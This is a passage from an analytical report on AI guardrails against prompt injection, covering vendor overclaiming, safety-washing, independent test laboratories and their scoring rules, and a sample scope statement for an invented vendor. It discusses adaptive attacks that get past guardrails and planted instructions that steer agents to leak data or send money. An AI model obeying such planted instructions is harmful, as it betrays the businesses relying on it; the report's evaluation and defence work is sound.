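Vendors know what these buyers need. The Agent Security Index entry for F5's guardrails lists "day-1 compliance guardrails" and "audit-ready logging" among the features. A good log is useful, and wanting one is sensible. But the log helps satisfy the auditor even if the guardrail catches only 10% of attacks, so these buyers have little reason to ask for the detection rate.

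A well-known name also helps a vendor sell. Akerlof expects brand names to protect buyers, because a disappointed customer can stop buying everything the brand sells. But the security researcher Ross Anderson, whom Grigg quotes, says managers often buy products they know to be defective from "big name suppliers" because this makes them less likely to be fired when something goes wrong. A company that bought Lakera Guard from a start-up in 2024 had to defend an unusual choice, but today it can say "we use Check Point". A public bypass should reduce a big vendor's sales if Akerlof is right, but Anderson's explanation implies that it should make little difference as long as other companies keep buying.

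Outside rankings could help these buyers if they measured performance. Agent Security Index listed 102 tools on 20 November 2026 and promises that no vendor wrote its own ranking, but it still marked its laboratory results for the guardrails as "pending". Analysts often have business ties to the vendors they write about. SiliconANGLE's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026), analyst Jason English's report from the Black Hat security conference, describes 15 security vendors. To English's credit, a note at the end discloses that five of them are current or former customers of his firm and that the event covered the cost of attending. The article does mention "overfunded agentic security startups", but readers looking for a neutral guide would benefit from reading the note first.

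### Critics who sell tests

Mindgard's warnings about guardrails also serve its own business. On 1 June 2026 it launched GuardBuster, a paid test of guardrails and AI gateways (Salivio, 2026, *Mindgard launches GuardBuster to test AI guardrails*). Its chief product officer, Aaron Portnoy, described the service as a "complement to any guardrail", so anyone who buys a guardrail is a potential Mindgard customer.

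Mindgard, which sells security testing, writes that adaptive techniques can bypass every guardrail it has seen. This is believable because Nasr and colleagues, who had no such testing to sell, found much the same. But it shows only that each product failed at least once, not how often or after how much effort. Mindgard also reports that several customers found a large gap between a vendor's claimed detection rate and the rate under realistic attack. Those customers came to a testing company because they had a problem, so their experience doesn't show how common such gaps are.

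Mindgard also compares the vendors' benchmark scores with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The comparison is fair in that both involve better results in testing than in use, but it also suggests guilt. Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. Tuning a guardrail to public benchmarks is much more ordinary, and a vendor that does it may not realize how little the score means. Mindgard still calls guardrails a valuable layer of defense.

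Testing companies have an interest in alarming results, and the people who order the tests can too. In *Black Hat State of Security Vendors*, Schneier (2026) quotes Andy Ellis, who surveyed the conference's exhibitors and found tools that merely tell customers how bad things are "frustratingly plentiful". A reader replied that such tools also help a company's security chief argue for a bigger budget.

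Buyers can account for this interest by asking a tester for the same details they would ask of a vendor, including the number of attempts, the settings and which products held up. If a tester has never published a good result for a guardrail, the products on the market may be poor, or the tester may be leaving out good results.

Some companies with AI products to test are buying the testers. CrowdStrike is buying Dreadnode, which attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses, and Fiddler AI, which blocks malicious prompts. OpenAI, which makes agents, now owns Promptfoo, which tests them. These purchases may improve the products, but customers can no longer treat Dreadnode or Promptfoo as independent of its owner.

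### What safety-washing means

Safety-washing means making a product or company look safer than it is for gain. The term comes from "greenwashing", which means making a business look kinder to the environment than it is. Lizka Vaintrob's forum post *beware safety washing* (January 2023) applied the term to companies that exaggerate how much they care about safety, as well as to products. Vaintrob pointed out that a company has less reason to do safety work if it can get the benefits of a "safe" label without it. Akerlof's model also predicts this harm.

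AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) later used the word to criticize the British government's meeting at Bletchley Park. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave it a separate, technical meaning: misrepresenting gains in a model's general capabilities as progress in safety.

"Safetywashing" calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then measured how closely the models' rankings on various safety benchmarks followed that score. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences. The paper counts anything below 40% as low. A developer could therefore raise its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model, then advertise the result as safety research.

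A guardrail can get undeserved credit in a similar way if the model behind it resists nearly all attacks by itself, as the newest Claude models did in Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode.

A 2026 conference paper, *Safety Washing*, uses the term to mean that current evaluations systematically overestimate models' safety, whether or not anyone intends it. The idea is useful, but it makes the term riskier to use, because a reader may mistake criticism of a benchmark for an accusation of deceit.

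AI-washing, which *Criminally Overhyped* (Hodge, 2026) defines as exaggerating or fabricating a company's development or use of AI, is different from safety-washing. A vendor would be AI-washing but not safety-washing if it sold the five word patterns from the contract study as "advanced AI" and truthfully reported that they caught 22% of attacks. A vendor that uses a real neural network and claims it stops every attack may be safety-washing, but it isn't AI-washing.

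### What it takes to prove the charge

A vendor can make the same misleading claim through honest error or safety-washing, so the claim alone can't prove safety-washing. The profit motive can't prove it either, since every vendor wants sales. Proving it requires evidence of what the vendor knew or avoided finding out.

An accuser could prove intent by showing that the vendor had a bad test result when it published a good one. The evidence could be internal messages, a former employee's account or a dated report from an outside researcher. Recklessness means making a claim without caring whether it is true. A vendor would be reckless if it published a detection rate without running any test, or if it repeated an old claim without investigating a detailed report of a bypass.

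Even when the timeline is well documented, it can be hard to judge whether a vendor was dishonest, as AWS's Sandbox mode shows. After BeyondTrust's report, AWS took almost four months to say it would change the words "complete isolation", and for at least some weeks of that time it knew the claim was wrong. But it had tried to make the claim true and then corrected the wording, which looks more like slowness than dishonesty. The charge of dishonesty would be much stronger if AWS had kept the old wording for another year.

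A commenter on Vaintrob's post worried that the word would become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different view of safety, because nobody can measure safety the way they can measure carbon emissions. That is a good reason to be careful about applying the word to a whole company. The worry applies less to a guardrail, because people can measure its detection rate, but "overclaim" is still the safer word for most product claims.

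### What restrains overclaiming

Public bypass reports have the best record of getting vendors to fix flaws and correct claims. After outside reports, AWS changed its description and later closed the gap, and vendors fixed five of the seven sandbox flaws that Pillar Security found. But such reports lead to corrections of only one flaw or one sentence at a time. Vercel, for instance, added warnings to its documentation but left its promise of no risk in place.

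Grigg describes what happened after a Californian law began to require companies to tell people when their personal data had leaked. In February 2005 the data company ChoicePoint disclosed a major breach, its share price fell, and other companies revealed similar breaches within a month. Grigg suspects that such breaches had always happened but had not been disclosed. Guardrail bypasses may also be common and rarely disclosed.

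Reputation works only if customers notice failures. Grigg compares Visa, which suffers millions of small frauds a year and can measure how well its defenses work, with Barings, a bank that seemed secure until a single breach destroyed it. A guardrail on a public chatbot is like Visa's defenses because users try to get past it every day, but a guardrail on an agent that pays invoices may face one serious attack in five years. Until that attack, a bad product has the same record as a good one.

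Large customers can test products themselves, and vendors listen to them. Anthropic, for instance, added logs to Claude Cowork after companies found they couldn't monitor it. But a large customer that finds a guardrail's weaknesses usually has no reason to publish them, so smaller buyers learn nothing from the test.

Some vendors compete on candor. At Black Hat, Aimee Simpson of the security company Huntress told English that "we try not to overuse AI buzzwords here" and that customers care about results. Economists have reason to expect this to work. Athenarium's *Cars and lemons* quotes David Autor's 2004 lecture notes, which describe a "full disclosure principle" that reverses the lemons effect. If sellers can credibly disclose quality, good products drive down the price of bad ones.

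Suppose Vendor A in the earlier example could prove cheaply that its guardrail prevents $160,000 of losses. Buyers would conclude from Vendor B's lack of proof that its product is the weak one, and pay B no more than $40,000. A could then charge enough to cover its costs. This depends on proof that buyers trust, which a vendor's own benchmark doesn't provide.

Vendors have won some praise for candor, as Anthropic did from Willison for its account of its sandboxes, but that isn't evidence of extra sales. The pattern of candor also fits the lemons model fairly well. Check Point, Akamai and Vercel are most careful in their technical documentation, whose readers will install the product and soon discover what it does. They are boldest on sales pages and in announcements, whose readers mostly can't check the claims. The model predicts that vendors would write more careful sales pages if buyers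 started testing products before paying.

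## Independent test laboratories and their rules

A vendor with a better product needs proof that buyers trust, and an independent laboratory could supply it. In March and April 2026, SecureIQLab and NSS Labs, two laboratories in Austin, Texas, published methods for testing guardrails and AI firewalls.

### Who controls the test

A laboratory can call itself independent simply because no vendor owns it. Buyers learn more by asking who controls five decisions:

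1. Who pays for the test? A vendor that commissions a private test can usually keep a bad result to itself.
2. Who chooses the products? If vendors have to volunteer, those that expect to do badly can stay away.
3. Who sets the configuration? Different settings probably explain much of the gap between Amazon's scores in the two vendor-run comparisons.
4. Who may withdraw? If vendors can leave after seeing their scores, mostly good scores will remain.
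5. Who may advertise the result? A laboratory that sells advertising rights will find its best customers among the vendors that did well.

A test can fall short on one of these and still be informative. For example, Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs test of auto mode, but the testers used attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen.

### SecureIQLab's plan for AI firewalls

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (4 March 2026) is a public plan for a comparative test. SecureIQLab registered it with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an association of security vendors and testers. To comply with AMTSO's standard, a laboratory must announce its test publicly and attest that it will treat all products equally and disclose its funding and any material conflicts of interest. SecureIQLab is solely responsible for the plan's content.

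| Decision | SecureIQLab's rule |
|---|---|
| Who pays | SecureIQLab funds the test itself |
| Who chooses the products | SecureIQLab, by market presence, analyst coverage or novelty; it can buy a product if the vendor doesn't volunteer |
| Who sets the configuration | SecureIQLab, using the vendor's recommended defaults |
| Who may withdraw | Vendors, on three limited grounds |
| Who may advertise | Vendors that buy marketing rights |

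These rules are better than those behind the vendor-run comparisons described earlier. The main weakness is the last rule, because SecureIQLab needs some vendors to score well enough to want to advertise, even though it doesn't need any particular vendor to win.

SecureIQLab considered 18 products, including Check Point's Lakera, Akamai's and Cloudflare's firewalls, Google's Model Armor, F5's guardrails and Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails aren't among them, so a company choosing between its cloud provider's guardrail and a specialist's may not find both in the results.

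The plan has 24 attack scenarios. Eight concern what users send to the application, 13 what the model sends back, and three the documents that the application looks up for the model. Only five have prompt injection in their titles. The rest include oversized prompts, toxic content and invented academic citations. One tests whether the application properly encodes web code written by the model, which is normally a job for the application's developers and not for a firewall.

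SecureIQLab's test excludes standalone firewalls for agents. One scenario, "excessive agency", tests whether a product stops unsafe plugin actions, but SecureIQLab states that it doesn't assess the wider system that runs an agent. A good score would therefore mostly reflect how well a product protects a chatbot that answers from company documents. A vendor that used such a score to sell protection for agents would be overclaiming.

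There are also eight well-chosen harmless scenarios, including security training material that discusses prompt injection, order numbers that look like passwords, 16-digit numbers that aren't payment cards, and long documents. Several detectors misclassified similar look-alikes in the academic tests. But because all eight are hard cases, the share that a product wrongly blocks won't match its false positive rate in a company's ordinary traffic.

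### What default settings compare

SecureIQLab plans to turn on every relevant protection that is generally available, keep the vendor's documented defaults, and add no custom tuning. This is realistic because many customers never change the defaults, and it keeps vendors from preparing special settings for the test. Vendors can comment on the configuration before testing starts.

Vendors recommend different starting thresholds. Check Point's default is its strictest level, while Google suggests a more lenient one. If Check Point's product caught more attacks and raised more false alarms, readers couldn't tell whether it had a better detector or just a stricter threshold.

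In Check Point's case, the rule may not determine a single configuration. SecureIQLab wants both the documented defaults and a configuration "aligned with publicly available vendor guidance", but Lakera publicly advises against evaluating the product at its default. SecureIQLab promises to disclose any departure from its baseline. It could avoid the problem by testing each product at two or three levels and publishing the detection and false positive rates for each.

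### Two different products, one score

SecureIQLab scores each attack scenario on a four-step scale that combines blocking with logging. The table applies the scale to two invented products, assuming all 24 scenarios count equally.

| Outcome | Score | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the attack and logs it | 100% | 0 scenarios | 8 scenarios |
| Blocks it without a useful log | 75% | 16 scenarios | 0 scenarios |
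| Logs it but lets it through | 25% | 0 scenarios | 16 scenarios |
| Does neither | 0% | 8 scenarios | 0 scenarios |
| Total | | 50% | 50% |

The total score hides a difference between Products A and B that matters to buyers. Product A stops two-thirds of attacks but records none of them, while Product B stops only one-third but records them all. A company whose agent can make payments should probably prefer A. A company that already limits its agent with a strong boundary, and mainly wants to know when someone is attacking it, might prefer B.

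An overall score can also hide which attacks succeed. A product that failed all five prompt injection scenarios and did perfectly on the other 19 would score 79%. One that failed only the scenario about agents' actions would score 96%.

SecureIQLab intends to weight the scenarios by risk and relevance to businesses, which would break some of these ties and create others. Its plan doesn't include the weights, so readers can't work out which ties would be broken or created.

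The plan also has no scoring rule for the harmless scenarios, since its four steps cover only responses to threats. If each harmless scenario counted as much as each attack, with 100% for letting the input through, a product that blocked and logged everything would score 75%, with full marks on the 24 attacks and none on the eight harmless scenarios. A product that blocked and logged 16 of the attacks and raised no false alarms would also score 75%, although only the second product would be usable. Separate figures for attacks and false alarms would distinguish the two.

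The scale also has no step for a product that blocks an attack nine times in ten. SecureIQLab will run each case several times, so its tests could produce such a result, and the one failure matters a great deal when an attacker can retry.

### Withdrawals and missing results

A vendor can withdraw if its product is out of scope or not yet generally available, or if SecureIQLab decides that publication wouldn't serve the public interest. Expecting a bad score isn't a valid reason. If a vendor withdraws after testing, the report will list its product as "Tested, not published", so buyers will at least know that a result exists.

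The public-interest ground is the loosest of the three, because SecureIQLab alone decides what it means. Vendors can apply until the end of the dispute phase, by which time they have seen their preliminary scores. They can also choose in advance to skip some areas of the test. SecureIQLab will disclose any skipped areas, but readers comparing two totals will need to check whether they cover the same scenarios.

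Vendors get two weeks to dispute their results, and SecureIQLab may retest a product if it confirms a configuration error. This protects vendors from unfairly low scores, but it doesn't catch scores that are too high, since no vendor has a reason to report its own.

SecureIQLab's earlier *Advanced Cloud Firewall (ACFW) v1.6 CyberRisk Comparative Report* (2024) gives no overall scores for two of the 12 vendors, Barracuda and Sophos, and has the words "Contact SecureIQLab" in their place. SecureIQLab revised the report ten weeks after publishing it. Its new plan rules out changing results after the final report.

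AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the registration page for the test, gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date. Searches found no published results. The test may be running late, which the plan allows for, or the report may be hard to find. The test is registered as TP193, but the plan's compliance statement gives TP158, the number of a different SecureIQLab test. This is probably a copying error, but it could mislead someone who looks up the test by number.

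### NSS Labs and the companies that helped it

NSS Labs published a two-part white paper on 18 March 2026. The first part, *AI security beyond the model*, explains why protecting the model isn't enough, and the second lists questions for buyers. NSS Labs (2026) said it developed the research "in collaboration with" Amazon Web Services, F5 and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails.

Two NSS Labs employees wrote the paper, and the named contributors are two people from F5, two from AWS and one from Microsoft. F5 offers the paper on its website. Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, described the three companies as supporting the paper. NSS Labs didn't say in its announcement whether any of them paid for the paper.

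F5's *Setting the standard* calls NSS Labs independent and describes the lack of accepted standards for testing AI security controls as "the gap we set out to close". A vendor that helps set such standards also helps decide what counts as a good product.

This influence needn't be improper, because vendors know a lot about how guardrails fail. The NSS Labs questions are also useful. NSS Labs tells buyers to ask for the test method, its coverage limits and the false positives that come with a detection rate, and to ask whether a guardrail that times out blocks traffic or lets it pass. Few vendors advertise this timeout behavior, and a detection rate doesn't measure it.

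The paper's main conclusions are less neutral. NSS Labs calls runtime controls outside the model "essential", and F5 sells such controls. NSS Labs also urges buyers to demand independent validation, and it sells testing services, including to security vendors, as the menu on its *Research* (2026) shows. Both conclusions may be right, but F5 and NSS Labs benefit from them. Buyers can use the paper as a list of questions, but not as independent evidence that guardrails work.

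The test method that followed is more promising. On 28 April, NSS Labs (2026) described a test with hundreds of thousands of attack variations, covering agents and their tool calls as well as chat. Vendors don't get "full visibility" into the test cases in advance, which makes it harder to tune a product to them, though that wording could still allow partial access. NSS Labs invited vendors and customers to comment on the method. Its lead partner is the testing company Keysight.

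NSS Labs will test each product on its publicly documented features and doesn't intend to name a single winner. This avoids SecureIQLab's problem of reducing different products to one number. But if NSS Labs takes a product's features from a manual that lists only detection, nobody will test the claim on the sales page that the product prevents attacks. A search didn't find any published results from this test either.

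### Older disputes over security tests

Antivirus vendors and testers founded AMTSO in 2008, after years of argument about what made a test fair. Vendors therefore helped write the rules for testing their own products, and laboratories could cite those rules when a vendor complained.

A dispute between NSS Labs and the security company CrowdStrike shows why both sides wanted rules. In February 2017, CrowdStrike asked a US court to stop NSS Labs from publishing a test of its Falcon product. The court refused, and NSS Labs published the test. In 2018, NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and AMTSO, alleging that they had conspired against testers that didn't follow AMTSO's standard. NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike in 2019 and retracted its result, conceding that it hadn't completed the test or properly switched on the product's prevention features. NSS Labs closed in 2020 and later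 reopened.

If CrowdStrike had been able to block publication, buyers could not have trusted published tests, because vendors would have blocked the unfavorable ones. But NSS Labs had published a score for a product that it hadn't set up correctly. SecureIQLab's plan deals with both problems by letting vendors check the configuration and dispute the results, but not veto the report. Labs also need to configure guardrails carefully, because some block nothing until someone changes the mode.

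Laboratories that rely on vendors to volunteer can lose participants. The nonprofit MITRE evaluates products that detect attacks on company networks. The number of vendors taking part fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025 (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly withdrew from the 2025 round. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said the team makes the test harder every year and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right".

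In September 2026, the British laboratory SE Labs announced a rival program called PIVOT. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, all past participants in MITRE's evaluation, have joined it. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027. Poireault reports that PIVOT will trace each attack to see whether a product only detected it, stopped it before serious harm, or detected it but still let the attacker go further. This breakdown is more informative than a single total score.

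It isn't clear why vendors withdrew from MITRE's test. It may have taken too much work, or they may have feared a poor result. Either way, a laboratory that relies on vendors to volunteer can lose them by making its test harder, which gives it a reason to make the next one easier. A laboratory that can buy the products itself doesn't have this problem.

SE Labs will also show its evidence to the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester before publication, which is a useful check if those firms have no business ties to the vendors. Vendors will learn about their gaps before the public sees any results.

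### "99.07% vault"

SecureIQLab has published results for another product type, cloud firewalls, which are ordinary network firewalls running on rented servers. Its *ACFW v2.0 CyberRisk Validation Comparative Report* page describes running about 4,500 attacks against products on identical Amazon servers. Twelve vendors enrolled and 11 completed the test. The average security score was 64.55%.

Palo Alto Networks came first with 99.07% and advertised the result in *99.07% vault vs. 64.55% screen door*. The score is real, but the advertisement goes beyond it in several ways.

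The advertisement's headline compares the winner with the average instead of the runner-up. Its text then claims that Palo Alto "crushed the next closest vendor by nearly 20 points". In an earlier blog post, Palo Alto Networks (2026) had claimed only that the next closest "Leader" scored 79.52%. SecureIQLab assigns its Leader tier on security and ease of operation together, so a vendor outside that tier could have had a higher security score. The advertisement's claim may still be right, but it leaves out the word "Leader".

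"Vault" also suggests that almost nothing gets in. Palo Alto blocked all the advanced evasion attacks, which covered 52 techniques. If those 52 were a random sample of independent attacks, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate would be 5.6%.

According to a footnote, the test "directly validates" services that power Palo Alto's entire firewall platform. SecureIQLab tested one virtual firewall on one type of Amazon server. The services may work equally well elsewhere, but SecureIQLab didn't test them there.

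None of this is evidence about AI firewalls. Palo Alto doesn't claim the score for Prisma AIRS, but buyers could easily assume it applies there too. They could make the same mistake with F5. On 3 August, F5 (2026) advertised a score of 92.7% in SecureIQLab's web application protection test. That score doesn't apply to F5's guardrails, which are a separate product.

Vendors have to buy the right to use SecureIQLab's results in marketing, so the lab could prevent much of this by requiring every advertisement to name the product, version and test dates, and to give the runner-up's score next to any average. Such terms might make the license harder to sell.

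### Two ranges for the same test

SecureIQLab's cloud firewall scores have appeared in two versions, both dated 19 March 2026. One is in a SecureIQLab press release (2026), and the other is in BriefGlance's *Cloud Firewalls Have a 54-Point Security Gap, Landmark Study Finds* (2026), which contains the same quotations from company officials.

| Version | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
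| Press release | 36.3% | 98.5% | 66.7% |
| BriefGlance | 44.81% | 99.07% | 64.5% |

The BriefGlance figures match Palo Alto's advertised score and SecureIQLab's own page, which gives a 54-point spread and an average of 64.55%. The lowest and highest scores both rise between the two versions while the average falls, so a single typing error can't explain the difference.

Palo Alto's published component scores suggest an explanation. It scored 97.22% for stopping common threats, 98.4% for compliance, and 100% in several other categories:

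- (97.22 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 99.07
- (97.22 + 100 + 98.4) / 3 = 98.54

SecureIQLab may therefore have averaged three components in each version but changed one of them, including compliance only in the press release. This is a guess from one vendor's numbers, and neither company has confirmed it. SecureIQLab doesn't mention a correction in the release or on its page.

Palo Alto comes first under either formula, but the lowest score differs by 8.5 points. Since the choice of formula can move a score that far, buyers shouldn't read much into a five-point gap between two products in the middle of the table.

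BriefGlance lists 48.73% as the average failure rate against advanced evasion, but that is the average score, so the failure rate was 51.27%. SecureIQLab itself concluded from the average score that most firewalls missed more than half of the techniques. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the average. If five of 11 firewalls scored 30% and six scored 64%, the average would be below 50% even though most had caught more than half.

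### What a laboratory can settle

A laboratory can test many products against the same attacks under the same rules, which is enough to identify very weak products and refute absolute claims. It can also check whether a guardrail blocks anything at all with the vendor's recommended settings, as buyers often assume it does.

AMTSO's standard helps make tests fair. John Hawes, AMTSO's chief operating officer, said in SecureIQLab's press release that the standard is meant to show whether a laboratory applied its method equally to every product. A test can pass this check and still be of little use to buyers if all the products face the same outdated attacks.

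SecureIQLab plans to use predefined cases and some manual attacks by testers. It doesn't state how many attempts the testers get or whether they may adapt to each product's responses, although Nasr and colleagues showed how much adapting matters. SecureIQLab's head of engineering, Ahmed Garhy, made a similar point in CIO Influence when promoting the company's automated testing platform, saying that a platform using static test scripts "will fall behind before results are published".

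Product updates can also make test results out of date. SecureIQLab scheduled nine weeks between the start of AI firewall testing and publication. At Check Point's usual update pace, its cloud guardrail could have changed about 60 times by publication day and its self-hosted version four times. The cloud firewall results came out almost five months after testing ended. Most updates probably improve a product, but some make it worse. ProtectAI's second detector, for example, did worse than its first on one company's contracts.

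Laboratories could shorten this delay by repeating a small part of the test every month with new attacks and publishing the version number with each result. They would also need to give skilled attackers a fixed amount of time, such as two days per product, and report how long the attackers took to bypass each guardrail, if they succeeded. This would cost more than rerunning old scripts. Even then, a laboratory can't reproduce a particular buyer's emails, tools and permissions, so its results are best used to decide which two or three products deserve a trial on the buyer's agent.

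## Writing a scope statement and testing it before purchase

Once test results have narrowed the choice to two or three products, a buyer can ask each vendor for a scope statement, a written account of what the product prevents and under which conditions, what evidence supports those claims, and what the product does not cover. One page is enough. The buyer can then test the product against the statement.

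Larkfield, an invented vendor, advertises a guardrail that "stops 99% of prompt injections". A wholesaler considering it for a purchasing agent like the one in the first section asks how Larkfield measured the 99%. Larkfield's engineers explain that they entered 2,000 English attack prompts from public collections as chat messages, with the guardrail at its strictest setting. At that setting, it also flagged 3% of harmless messages. In a second test, on tool responses at the setting they recommend to customers, the guardrail caught 88% of attacks.

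The 99% is accurate, but the wholesaler can't have it. Its agent reads about ten tool responses per task, so a false positive rate of 3% would interrupt about 26% of harmless tasks. At the recommended setting the rate is 0.4%, which interrupts about 4%. Larkfield drops the slogan and writes this instead:

| Field | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Harms covered | Instructions planted in content the agent reads that make it leak data, change an order or send money |
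| Harms not covered | Instructions an employee types; planted text that only changes the agent's answer |
| Assumed attacker | An outsider who can email the agent and edit pages it reads, and who sees its replies but not the guardrail's scores |
| Inputs and languages | Text of emails, web pages and other tool responses; English and German; no images or audio |
| Required configuration | Level 2, block mode, every tool response routed through the guardrail, block on time-out |
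| Version and date | 4.2, tested 12–23 October 2026 |
| Detection and false positives | 88% of 1,000 planted instructions (95% confidence interval 86–90%); flagged 0.4% of 5,000 harmless tool responses |
| Fixed test of a whole agent | Harm in 2% of 300 scenarios, compared with 12% without the guardrail |
| Adaptive test | Two testers reached 5 of 10 goals in three days, the first after nine hours |
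| Who tested | Larkfield ran the fixed tests; an outside firm that it paid ran the adaptive test |
| Known bypasses | One open since 3 September, affecting long documents (workaround: a length limit); two fixed in 4.1 |
| Withdrawal | Larkfield will withdraw the 88% if a test under these conditions gives a 95% interval entirely below 85% |

### Why each field is there

Buyers can use the six-part reading of a claim, described earlier, to find gaps in what a vendor has published. They can then ask the vendor for a scope statement that fills those gaps and also gives results under attack, known bypasses and a condition for withdrawal.

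Larkfield has to name harms because a single rate for "prompt injection" averages over very different attacks. Liu grouped the attacks in one public test by goal. Those that asked the model to perform an unrelated task were the hardest to catch. PIGuard, which had been trained on similar inputs, caught 93% of them at a 1% false positive rate. The next best detector caught 39%, and the others at most 20%. Results also depend on the attack's route. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's model resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones. By those figures, indirect attacks succeeded 287 times as often. The test concerned a model and not a guardrail, but a buyer who saw only the higher figure for either would overestimate its resistance to indirect attacks.

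The list of exclusions is most useful before the purchase. On 20 August 2026, Cloudflare extended its detection of leaked passwords to another part of web requests. Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) states that credentials sent by one standard login method had previously been "not covered by default". Customers who first learned of the gap from that entry did not know about it until it had been closed.

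Larkfield describes the assumed attacker so that both sides know which failures count. A guardrail for supplier emails doesn't need to stop a dishonest employee, because that employee can email the price list without an agent's help.

The entry for inputs should include their format. In Liu's study, removing markup from attack-free pages of software documentation cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 24.6% to 5.6%. The pages' tables, badges and links had triggered most of the false alarms.

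Configuration can matter just as much. One of Liu's detectors, Sheltron, relies on the customer to declare where each text came from. When Liu declared customer-service data as tool responses instead of "other", the false positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. A customer who got that setting wrong would think the product was broken. Routing can also fail. In the troubleshooting advice for its web firewall, Cloudflare asks customers to check whether they have allowed the attacker's address and whether attacks are reaching their servers without passing through Cloudflare. Buyers also need to know such conditions before an attack.

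The product version and test date identify what the testers tested. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026) lists rule changes to its web firewall on both 25 and 26 August, so a test result dated only "August 2026" could describe any of at least three sets of rules.

Larkfield gives the detection and false positive rates together because either one means little alone. It separates the fixed results from the adaptive ones because a good fixed score predicts little about an attacker who retries. Its adaptive test was small, and the wording should reflect that. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* sets a good example by stating that its result is "consistent with, but does not establish" the hypothesis that rules enforced outside the model are harder to get past.

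Naming the tester and the payer lets a reader decide how far to trust the numbers.

The entry for known bypasses gives the status of each one because customers need a workaround for an open bypass and an update for a fixed one. The entry may also be the only place where customers learn about some failures. If a classifier misses an attack but has no bug, the vendor can reply that the product works as designed, as Anthropic did about auto mode, and never issue a security notice.

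The withdrawal condition follows Herley's advice on making claims refutable. Larkfield can't respond to a bad result by changing what the 88% meant.

### Cards, safety cases, advisories and labels

Vendors already publish several kinds of disclosure that overlap with this page. The closest is the model card, a short document in which developers describe a model's training, intended use and test results. Liu could run most of the 15 detectors from their cards alone, but the cards were less helpful for judging scores. Wolf Defender's developers report a result on a test built from AgentDojo's attacks, but they haven't published their training data, so outsiders can't check whether the detector was trained on similar attacks. A card also usually describes the model but not the product around it, including its modes, thresholds and routing.

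AI labs publish system cards for new models and their safeguards. These can run to more than a hundred pages and often contain better evidence than a scope statement could hold. But a purchasing manager who wants to know about instructions planted in German emails may not find the answer quickly, or at all.

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The wholesaler might argue that a hostile email can't make its agent pay a stranger. That argument would rest mainly on the payment system, which pays only approved suppliers, and the guardrail would add a little support. Larkfield can't write this safety case because it doesn't control the agent's permissions, but its scope statement would be one piece of evidence in the wholesaler's safety case.

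A security advisory covers one flaw, usually after someone has found it. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (26 October 2026), a similar kind of account, describes how a mismatched setting on its AI service triggered a bug in SGLang, software for running models, and exposed pages of working memory across requests. It also explains how Cloudflare addressed the problem. Customers need such notices, but a buyer couldn't learn from even a complete collection of them which attacks a guardrail misses in ordinary use. A vendor can list its advisories under known bypasses.

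A label reduces a product to a grade. No established label for guardrails seems to exist yet. The nearest thing is AIRQ, a rating of agents from the security company Adversa AI, which reviewed 100 of them in the second quarter of 2026. According to the headline of Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), only 11% "survive a single hostile document". Tech Times calls the assessment independent, although Adversa sells AI security. The rating can help buyers make a shortlist, but before applying a grade to their own agent, they would need to know what "survive" means and which attack, settings and number of attempts were used. A label would therefore work best as a summary above a scope statement.

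### Cloudflare's test of its own web firewall

Vendors sometimes publish their own failures. Cloudflare's *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (29 September 2026) describes an attack on the company's web application firewall (WAF), which inspects requests to a website for attacks such as SQL injection. A WAF is a different type of product from a guardrail, so the results don't measure how well Cloudflare detects prompt injection.

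Cloudflare built a tester that adapted each request according to what the firewall had blocked or let through, in order to explore variations "that a fixed test might miss". The company ran it across six categories of attack on a separate test system and found "detection gaps worth fixing". It reported how the tester worked, what had got through and what it had done in response.

Cloudflare's published results cover several fields of a scope statement: the attacker, the adaptive result, the tester, and the known bypasses with their status. Cloudflare deserves credit for publishing them, but it tested in a staging environment, not on a customer's website, and a vendor that tests itself can choose which results to publish.

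Cloudflare's other posts are bolder. It promises to "stop attacks" in the full title of *Adaptive application security for the AI era* (2026), which appeared the same day. In June, it had argued in *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) that detections now need to be in place before anyone discovers a flaw. It gave the example of React2Shell, a vulnerability for which it had a protective rule running hours before the official advisory. That example is compatible with the September gaps, because a firewall can protect against one new flaw early and still miss variations on older attacks. A customer who reads only one of the three posts will get a lopsided picture, whereas a scope statement would include both the early success and the gaps.

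SecureIQLab, an outside laboratory, reduced the results of thousands of simulated attacks to summary scores in its *Cloud WAAP Cloudflare CyberRisk Report* (2024). The score for operational efficiency was 89%, above the group average. Customers can compare these scores across vendors. A description of the attacks that got through is harder to compare, but more useful to a customer who has to add a rule or a workaround.

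Guardrail vendors could use the same method. AI models can now do much of the retrying, so a vendor that has never run an adaptive test has less excuse than it did two years ago.

### The wholesaler tests Larkfield

The wholesaler now checks whether Larkfield's figures hold for its own agent, starting with harmless inputs. Staff draw 500 finished tasks at random from three months of the agent's logs and replay every tool response through the guardrail. They draw whole tasks because one false alarm can stop a task. Liu also counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its tool responses.

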